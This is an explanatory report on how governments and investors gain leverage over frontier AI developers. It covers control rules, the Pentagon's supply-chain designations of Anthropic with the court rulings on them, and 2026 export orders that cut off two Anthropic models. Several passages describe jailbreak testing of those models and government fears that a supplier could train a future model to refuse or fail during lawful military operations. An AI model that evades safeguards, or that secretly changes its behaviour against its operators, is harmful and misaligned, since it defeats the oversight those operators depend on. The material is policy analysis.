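# State Influence over AI Companies: Government Pressure, Foreign Investors and Espionage

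## Who can influence an AI company, and how ownership becomes control

State influence over AI companies is the power of governments to change what developers of advanced AI build, sell or withhold. A company's own government or a foreign one can gain that power by buying from the company, licensing or blocking its products, owning shares in it, placing people inside it, or spying on it.

The companies at issue are frontier AI developers, firms that train models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's xAI are the usual examples. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computers can run the model without repeating the training or asking the developer. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares weights with nuclear technology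 and points out that weights, unlike a uranium enrichment plant, can be sent around the world within hours.

States want influence over AI companies for several reasons. *Who Governs the Machine?*, Tsiporah Fried's 2026 report for the Hudson Institute, cites an analysis according to which frontier AI will increasingly determine military effectiveness, cyber capability, intelligence work, scientific discovery and long-term economic strength. Cyber is the most concrete of these so far. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. A government might want such a model for its own hackers and defenders, and also want to keep it from everyone else's. Fried describes denying others access as an extension of Washington's controls on advanced chips. Part of the worry is distillation, in which a rival trains its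 own model on the outputs of an American one without needing the weights.

Influence over an AI company is worth more to a state than a copy of its model weights, at least over time, because stolen weights provide only the current model. A state that can steer the developer also has some say over the next model, including what it will refuse to do, who gets it first, and whether it is released at all.

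*The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that government control is almost inevitable because states have brought every technology that shifts their power under their authority for security uses. The nuclear case only partly supports this sweeping claim. The United States built the atomic bomb inside a government programme and let private firms in later, under strict rules. Private companies developed frontier AI, so a government that wants control has to get it from the people who already hold it.

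### A company's own government and a foreign one

Pressure from an AI company's own government is mostly open, and officials claim legal authority for it, so the company can usually find out what they want and contest it. In the early 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on military use of the company's AI, for instance, the administration issued a public order and Anthropic went to court.

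The other worry is a foreign state, which may act openly or secretly. Public Safety Canada's *Understanding foreign interference* distinguishes foreign influence, which it describes as a normal part of international affairs, from foreign interference, which is covert, deceptive or coercive. Lobbying, diplomacy and trade talks count as influence, while stealing technology and know-how counts as interference. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Defining foreign interference* makes nearly the same distinction and lists business and industry among the targets of interference.

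Both definitions depend more on how a state acts than on what it wants. By that standard, a publicly known investment is influence at most. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). If the UAE government secretly paid an engineer at one of those companies for design documents, that would be interference, even if it wanted the same knowledge from the investment.

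An open investment deal can serve as cover for taking a company's technology or data. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's bulletin *Protecting U.S. Emerging Technology Companies from Investment by Foreign Threat Actors* (2024) warns start-ups about investors who route money through intermediaries to hide its origin, or who ask for sensitive data as part of pre-investment checks and then withdraw. In one case it describes, a British firm agreed to a takeover by an investor in China and began handing over technology in exchange for part of the price. The investor later withdrew, and the firm faced bankruptcy. The bulletin does not name the firm, which makes the story hard to check. It also acknowledges that some of its warning signs are routine legal tactics, so an outsider who sees only the form of a deal often can't tell whether it is cover.

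Whether a government counts as "home" or "foreign" also depends on the observer's country. An American export order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide in June 2026, and a French government advisory council saw this as a foreign power using a kill switch.

### Votes, board seats and special shares

Leverage is the ability to change what a company does. It has four main forms: control through votes and board seats, which company law was built around; access to information; the company's dependence on money, chips or markets; and legal compulsion.

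A share is a portion of a company's ownership that normally carries a vote and a claim on the company's money. Shareholders elect the board of directors, which approves major decisions and hires or dismisses the chief executive. But a share's voting power need not match its economic value, so the size of a stake is a poor guide to what its owner can do. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic's founders' company holds 50.1 percent of general votes through a share with no economic value, while a separate trust elects a majority of the board.

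American law recognises this. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risk, works from a definition of control with no minimum percentage. Under eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, the current text of the rule, control is the power to determine, direct or decide important matters, "whether or not exercised". The power may come from a majority of votes, but also from board seats, contracts, a special share or an informal arrangement to act together. The rule comes with invented cases:

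| Foreign holding | What comes with it | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Right to terminate significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Vetoes, including over the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | One of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No |
| 20% | A binding promise of passivity and two narrow vetoes | No |
| 50%, split equally among five investors | Informal arrangement to act together | Yes |
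| 50%, split equally among five investors | No such arrangement | No |

The 7 percent holder, not the 20 percent holder, controls the company. Standard minority protections, such as the right to block a sale of all the company's assets or to buy enough new shares to avoid dilution, do not count as control by themselves. The test is different for arms exports, where eCFR's *§ 120.65 Foreign ownership and foreign control* defines foreign ownership as more than half the votes and foreign control as the ability to direct general policy or daily operations. Control is presumed starting at 25 percent.

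A golden share can give a government power over a company without any financial interest in it. Sarah Bauerle Danzman of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes it as a special class of stake that a company reserves for a government. The one the US government obtained in US Steel in 2025 has no economic value, but it lets Washington appoint one independent director and veto certain business decisions. China has used something similar since the early 2010s. Fortune (2025) reports small state stakes in the social media companies Sina Weibo and Kuaishou, and in units of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

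An investor can have varying degrees of influence over a company without controlling it. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, uses the term "material influence" for some of this range, and believes that Microsoft has had it over OpenAI since 2019. Microsoft acknowledged this. The CMA also investigated whether Microsoft had gained "de facto control" around November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. It concluded that Microsoft had not.

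### What an investor gets to know

Information is the second kind of leverage, and directors have the most access to it. Gasaway and Winter write in *The Board Observer* (2025) that Delaware courts give directors of companies incorporated there essentially unfettered access to corporate information. In return, directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty, which generally include keeping its secrets.

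Board observers attend meetings and usually receive the papers, but they have no vote and do not owe the company a director's duties. A contract sets what they may see and what they must keep confidential. Microsoft took an observer seat at OpenAI after Altman's return. Its representative could attend meetings and see confidential information but could not vote on choosing directors, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft to take non-voting, observer position on OpenAI's board* (2023). Observers are common, and Gasaway and Winter cite a 2024 survey in which 82 percent of venture capital funds reported using them.

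Investors can also get information rights without any seat. The usual terms appear in a template from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for American venture investors. NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) entitles a large investor to annual accounts, quarterly accounts within 45 days, and the budget, and lets it visit the premises and question the officers. The company may withhold trade secrets, and an optional clause denies foreign investors any "material non-public technical information". Frontier developers negotiate their own terms, so the template is only a baseline. These rights also lapse when a company goes public, as Anthropic did on 19 November 2026, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Investors then rely mostly on the company's public filings.

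### The same 3 percent under two contracts

A hypothetical AI developer has a billion shares priced at $200 each. A foreign state's investment fund buys 30 million of them for $6 billion, which gives it 3 percent of the company but no voting rights.

Under the first contract, the fund receives only quarterly accounts. In March the seven-member board debates whether to release a new model in June or spend the summer on security work, and votes four to three to release it. The fund learns of the model in June, when the public does. By mid-August it has the second-quarter accounts and can see how the launch affected revenue.

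Under the second contract, the fund holds the same shares but also has a board observer and a quarterly technical briefing. It hears the March debate and may see test results for a model nobody outside the company has used, the plan for the next data centre, and the security problems that made three directors want to wait. The observer can't vote, veto the release or remove anyone, and if the observer persuades nobody, the result is still four to three. But the state behind the fund has a three-month lead. It could tell its own laboratories which line of research worked, or its intelligence service where the company considers itself weak.

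The fund receives the same amount in both versions, for example $9 billion if the company later sells for $300 billion. Neither version gives it control. A headline about "a 3 percent stake" would describe both equally well.

CFIUS would treat them differently. Since 2020 its rules have also covered investments that fall short of control, if the American company deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The rules, published in the Federal Register as *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), list three triggers: access to important non-public technical information, a board or observer seat, and any involvement, other than by voting, in substantive decisions on such matters. The second contract would clearly meet the observer test. It is less clear whether the briefings would count as technical access.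 The rules' examples count it as access when a 4 percent investor gets the source code of a pipeline control system, but not when a 5 percent investor hears only that a prototype is complete. For a critical technology, a category made up largely of items on export-control lists, the information must also be necessary to develop or produce it. A briefing could therefore fall outside the definition even if it were very useful to a rival laboratory.

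Contracts can restrict what an investor learns about a company. The NVCA template lets a company send an observer out of the room when trade secrets come up, though the company may be reluctant to do that to an investor whose money it may want next year. The template's confidentiality clause also has exceptions. An investor can share information with its own stockholders in the ordinary course of business, provided that they keep it confidential, and can disclose whatever the law requires. These terms are routine for a private fund, but they could matter a great deal if the fund's only stockholder is a government and its home law may oblige it to assist that government.

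Board observers can also have influence. Gasaway and Winter note that observers can sway a board by asking pointed questions, and the CFIUS rules count advice to a decision-maker as involvement. But an observer has to persuade the directors, while someone with a veto can block a decision without their agreement.

### Dependence and legal compulsion

The third kind of leverage comes from developers' need for money, and an investor can have it without holding any rights. Frontier developers spend at a rate few companies have ever matched; Semafor puts Anthropic's computing bill at $1.25 billion a month or more. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls the leading laboratories commercially fragile because they depend heavily on continued market confidence. They are therefore likely to listen to an investor who might join the next funding round.

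How much a company listens to a backer depends on its alternatives. The round that MGX joined in 2026 raised $65 billion, and a company that can raise that much can probably do without most single backers. Chips and computing power are harder to replace. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission studied OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google, and found that the cloud companies supplied large amounts of discounted computing and obtained equity, certain consultation and control rights, and key technical information. A government could go much further and monopolise the computers needed for frontier training, though none has done so. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a state-run project to build highly general AI might do this, which would amount to a ban on frontier training elsewhere without nationalising any company.

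A state can also have leverage over a company because it is a large customer or can shut the company out of its territory. Companies can gain leverage over states as well. Fried argues that once a military relies on a model, the supplier's ability to suspend service gives it power over the state, and she reads the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic largely in those terms.

Legal compulsion, the fourth kind, is available mainly to the home government, because the company's offices, staff and bank accounts are in its jurisdiction. It can work very fast. The export order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and because the company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone. A foreign state usually lacks this power over an American developer, but it has authority over its own citizens and investors, so the NCSC advises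 start-ups to find out whether an investor's home law requires it to share data with its government.

### Judging a case of influence

The words "whether or not exercised" make sense in a rule for CFIUS, which has to act before any harm occurs, but they are less helpful for working out what a government has actually done. That requires knowing whether anyone used the power, what changed compared with what the company would have done anyway, and what held the government back, such as a court, a contract, a hostile board or a competing investor. Every answer also depends on the quality of the evidence.

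Some questions about an investor's influence are harder to answer than others, even in a well-documented commercial case with no state involved, such as Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. *Open and shut*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, reviews the CMA's findings on the case. The CMA found that Microsoft's veto rights were only typical protections for a financial investor, but the companies' internal documents showed that Microsoft used its position as the largest investor to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. There is therefore good evidence that Microsoft used its leverage, but it is much less clear which decisions would have gone differently without it. As for checks on that influence, Microsoft gave up its observer right in July 2024, after about seven months, but remained the largest investor.

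Few cases involving states have evidence that good. Contracts, court filings and share prospectuses are the most reliable sources, because people can face legal consequences for false statements in them. An official finding is weaker evidence when the agency keeps its reasons secret. Reports from unnamed officials may well be accurate, but outsiders can't check them, and much of what the public hears about espionage comes from such reports.

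## Government contracts and the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Like most large customers, a government that buys AI can ask the developer to change its rules as a condition of the sale, and can buy elsewhere if the developer refuses. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began as such a negotiation in autumn 2025. By March 2026 the Pentagon had formally declared the company a national security risk under two laws, a label that normally goes to firms tied to foreign adversaries, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes.

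The fullest account of the facts is Judge Rita Lin's 59-page ruling of 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Lin had the Pentagon's file and months of emails between the two sides, and neither side disputed most of the events she described. Her conclusions are more contested, because a second court has since reviewed much of the same evidence and ruled the other way.

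### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon's AI office. The government version, Claude Gov, had looser terms of use than the public one. Users could analyse foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations with it, but could not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision.

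Those two limits were only contract terms. Lin found that Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical means to enforce the policy.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" by the military and its contractors. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered similar wording in all the department's contracts for AI services, so Anthropic was now arguing against a department-wide policy. It agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon's buying power had therefore substantially changed the company's rules before the relationship broke down.

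Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a separate reason for each refusal. He told Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be very serious. On surveillance, he said that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. A promise to follow the law doesn't resolve that concern, which may be why months of exchanging drafts did not settle it. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

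The dispute worsened in January after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court file identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Lin noted that the file does not show whether the executive was worried about the operation's ethics, its legality, or Claude's ability to do the job. The file also contains no sign that Anthropic tried to stop anything.

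### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would let agencies exclude it on security grounds, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

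Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and similar users. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was ordering the designation and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power and also sell to the military.

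The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department's components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Civilian agencies had started earlier, based only on the president's post. The Treasury, the State Department and the federal housing finance agency all moved to cut off Claude, though none of them had a dispute with the company over weapons.

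### The two laws behind the designations

Hegseth signed two designation letters on the same day, each under a different statute (Mondaq, *Two Courts, Two Postures*). One was what is now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress wrote in 2010 because it feared that a globalised technology industry left military networks open to attack. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), applies more broadly, across federal purchasing. A company challenging a FASCSA exclusion must petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed both of its cases on 9 March.

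| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Danger it addresses | An "adversary" may sabotage, maliciously alter or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage, maliciously alter, extract data from or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Steps required | Consult officials; find in writing that exclusion is necessary and no milder measure is reasonably available; explain this to Congress | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, unless the matter is urgent; consider milder measures |
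| Whom it binds | Suppliers and subcontractors for the Pentagon's national security systems | The Pentagon, and contractors whose contracts contain FASCSA clauses |
| Where to challenge it | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |
| Result so far | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Both laws are narrower than Hegseth's post. The Justice Department told Lin's court that the section 3252 designation would not stop a military contractor from using Claude for its other customers. It would not even stop the contractor from using an ordinary Claude licence to write software for a military system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The FASCSA order can require more. Under the relevant contract clauses, a contractor may have to find out where it uses Anthropic's products in government work, report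 this, and stop if the Pentagon tells it to, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The law firm thinks the treatment of back-office uses will depend on the case. The government eventually conceded that the ban on "any commercial activity" had no basis in any statute.

### Lin's finding of retaliation

Lin provisionally blocked the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders on 26 March. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The company's central claim was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its speech.

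To win a retaliation claim, a company has to show that its protected speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Its lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk even if the company had refused the contract term silently. Lin did not accept this. The two restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a high-level clearance and agencies praised its product. Nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the disagreement, and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

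The government also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract said. Lin took this as an admission that signing on 27 February would not have prevented the designation. If so, the company's refusal to sign can't fully explain the designation.

The government had meanwhile changed its technical case against Anthropic. Michael's memo warned mainly that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour mid-operation. Anthropic responded with sworn statements that it cannot access, change or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems, and that any update requires training a new model, which the Pentagon tests before use. The government offered no evidence to the contrary, dropped the claim and argued instead that a future version might already be "poisoned" when it was delivered.

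Lin held that "adversary" and "subvert" in the statute refer to covert attacks, not to a company openly insisting on its contract terms. The procedure was also poor. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He produced it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The file contained no discussion of milder measures, and Anthropic had no chance to correct the mistake about how its technology works before the designation took effect.

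Retaliation cases rarely have evidence of motive as direct as these posts, in which the president called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth accused it of arrogance. The email of 4 March is harder to interpret. The government argued that it would hardly have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin thought the government was moving towards a deal in private while trying to make an example of the company in public. She accepted that the Pentagon might well have signed quietly once the punishment was over.

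Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy anything, and both sides agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and choose another supplier. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not argued it in enough detail.

### Why the D.C. Circuit thought motive irrelevant

On 8 April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case continued. The panel weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao focused on how unpredictable AI models are. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court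 Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

The D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* by a 2–1 vote on 25 September 2026. Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Rao joined, and Judge Henderson dissented.

Katsas's argument depends on the word "manipulate". Under FASCSA, a product is a supply-chain risk if someone could stop or disrupt it by manipulating how it is built or how it runs. In Katsas's view, Anthropic manipulates Claude by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. Because Anthropic does this openly, he called the manipulation a "certainty", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble, but wrote that the definition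 "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted by Bot Mutiny. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252, because that law refers to an adversary, which implies bad intent, while FASCSA refers to any person.

The evidence that Anthropic has no kill switch did not help the company here, because Katsas was concerned about the next version of Claude. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new model, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one indefinitely. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". He also accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic entirely instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

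Anthropic's constitutional arguments failed too. The majority agreed that the company's AI safety advocacy was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Katsas held that any error in failing to give advance notice was harmless, because the Pentagon sent its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth turned the company down on 3 June.

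Henderson read the same sentence of the statute more narrowly. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she thought it covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. On her reading, the law would not apply to a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that it relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

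The rulings interpret different statutes, so both can stand, but their findings about motive are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism drove the government's actions, while Katsas found no causal connection. They may differ partly because Lin was also judging the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott order, which went far beyond changing suppliers, while Katsas was judging only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Yet Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, and both courts treated Michael's memo as the main statement of the reasons, so it would be strange if one designation was retaliation and the other was ordinary contract management.

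The judges also saw Claude's record differently. The majority relied on cases where built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The example in Lin's file came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer faults the majority for giving weight to problems Anthropic had already resolved.

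### Should a supplier be able to alter a military tool?

The government's case is much stronger if it doesn't rely on a kill switch. The military might build its planning around Claude while Anthropic delivers a new model every few months. Nobody, including Anthropic, can inspect the weights and list everything the model will refuse to do. If Anthropic came to believe that a lawful operation was wrong, it could train the next version to refuse it, and the Pentagon's tests might miss the change. A right to sue for breach of contract would be little help to a commander whose system has just stopped working. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accuses Lin of giving too little weight to this uncertainty when the supplier of a mission-critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses".

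Anthropic's best reply to the sabotage concern is that the Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new version of Claude, which goes onto military systems only if they approve it. The government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other black-box model. Any AI supplier could hide something in an update. Anthropic differed in that it had said in advance, and in writing, which uses it objected to, which a saboteur would not be expected to do. Punishing Anthropic for that might lead other suppliers to keep quiet about their objections, and the Pentagon would then know less about the models it buys.

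Another point in the government's favor is that declining to buy Claude does not remove it from products that contractors build and sell to the military. Lin answered that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict unsuitable subcontractors.

The worry about updates seems a sound reason to keep Claude out of weapons systems, or to insist on more testing, but it doesn't explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude. It would also apply to every AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse something. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the majority's logic would also cover a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without enough protection, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying.

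### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring him to show hostility or a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required and that the panel's decision conflicted with Lin's. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question for the full court to settle, Foretek (2026) reported.

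Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks one is likely here because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still undecided when he wrote on 20 November. Until the court acts, the FASCSA designation stands. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

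Freedom Bunker reports that on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk and complained that its terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. His complaint seems to conflict with RedState's account of the case, in which Anthropic permitted weapons development and objected only to autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

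### What the blacklisting cost Anthropic

The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, which is little for a company with billions in revenue. If losing that money had been the only threat, Anthropic could have refused at little cost. It in effect offered to give up the money when it volunteered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

The designations threatened much more revenue than the contract was worth. Anthropic told Lin's court that, if the full set of measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. Those billions would be at least twenty times the contract's yearly value. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract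 switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

These estimates came from a company seeking an injunction, and the worst did not happen. The government cited Anthropic's growing revenue and valuation as evidence that the label had done little damage. Lin replied that the figures dated from after her March order had blocked most of the measures, so they couldn't show what the measures would have done. But the FASCSA designation was never suspended, and the company still went public at a value of almost $2 trillion. Lax enforcement may partly explain this. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* reported in April that the administration was letting employees and contractors continue to use Claude. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported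 that by September Anthropic was saying the designation had already cost it billions in lost business. It is unclear how much of that was due to the FASCSA order alone.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling could cost Anthropic other business too, even though the order covers only work for the Pentagon. Lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that can't easily separate its military work from its other work may find it simpler to drop Claude. The government would then get something close to the boycott that Hegseth announced in February, without having to defend it in court.

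### What rival developers agreed to

Hegseth could be blunt because he had other suppliers. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide AI to the Pentagon. Its terms reportedly included a "safety layer". In a memo to his staff, later published by The Information, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about what they had agreed. Amodei had just lost the Pentagon's business to a competitor, so his description needs checking against the contract. Hegseth's January instruction is better evidence of what the Pentagon wanted from all its AI suppliers. If his officials followed it, every AI contract signed since then permits any lawful use, and a supplier's safeguards have to work within that.

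Acting in a personal capacity, employees of rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In Lin's court, 38 people working at major AI companies also supported Anthropic, warning that the government's actions would discourage experts from speaking openly about how AI could cause a catastrophe.

The government has not found Anthropic easy to replace either. The military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites. In April, while the Justice Department was defending the designations, White House officials discussed how to work with Anthropic on the cyber-focused Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". Lin thought these dealings undercut the claim that anyone in government really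 feared sabotage. They also show Anthropic had some leverage, though not enough to get the designations withdrawn.

A company with a less sought-after model would find it harder to refuse. Henderson predicts in dissent that whichever contractor replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

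## Export orders and government review before release

A government that is only a customer can stop buying a model but can't stop anyone else from using it. The supply-chain-risk designations left Claude on sale to the rest of the world. In June 2026 the Trump administration claimed a much wider power. It invited developers to submit their most capable models for review before release, and ten days later it used export law to cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models already on the market.

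### The executive order of 2 June

American developers were already letting the government test unreleased models. The main tester was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that examines models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

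Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determine which AI models are "covered frontier models". Security agencies develop a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking, and set the threshold a model must cross to be covered. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partner" gets the model, and then help officials choose those partners.

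The 30 days come before the partners' early access, so the public may have to wait longer than a month. Because the threshold is secret, a developer has to ask whether its model is covered.

Taking part is voluntary, and under section 3(c) nothing in the review provisions authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have imposed a compulsory permit on his own, because that requires a statute and the order relies on none. He also seems to have had little interest in doing so. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, he was due to sign an earlier, broader draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

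### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only a limited group could use, but with extra safeguards against misuse, especially for hacking. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers spent thousands of hours looking for a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past such safeguards. They found none that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks, though Anthropic expected someone eventually would. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government then approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

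At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

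A warning from Amazon about a jailbreak led to the letter. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

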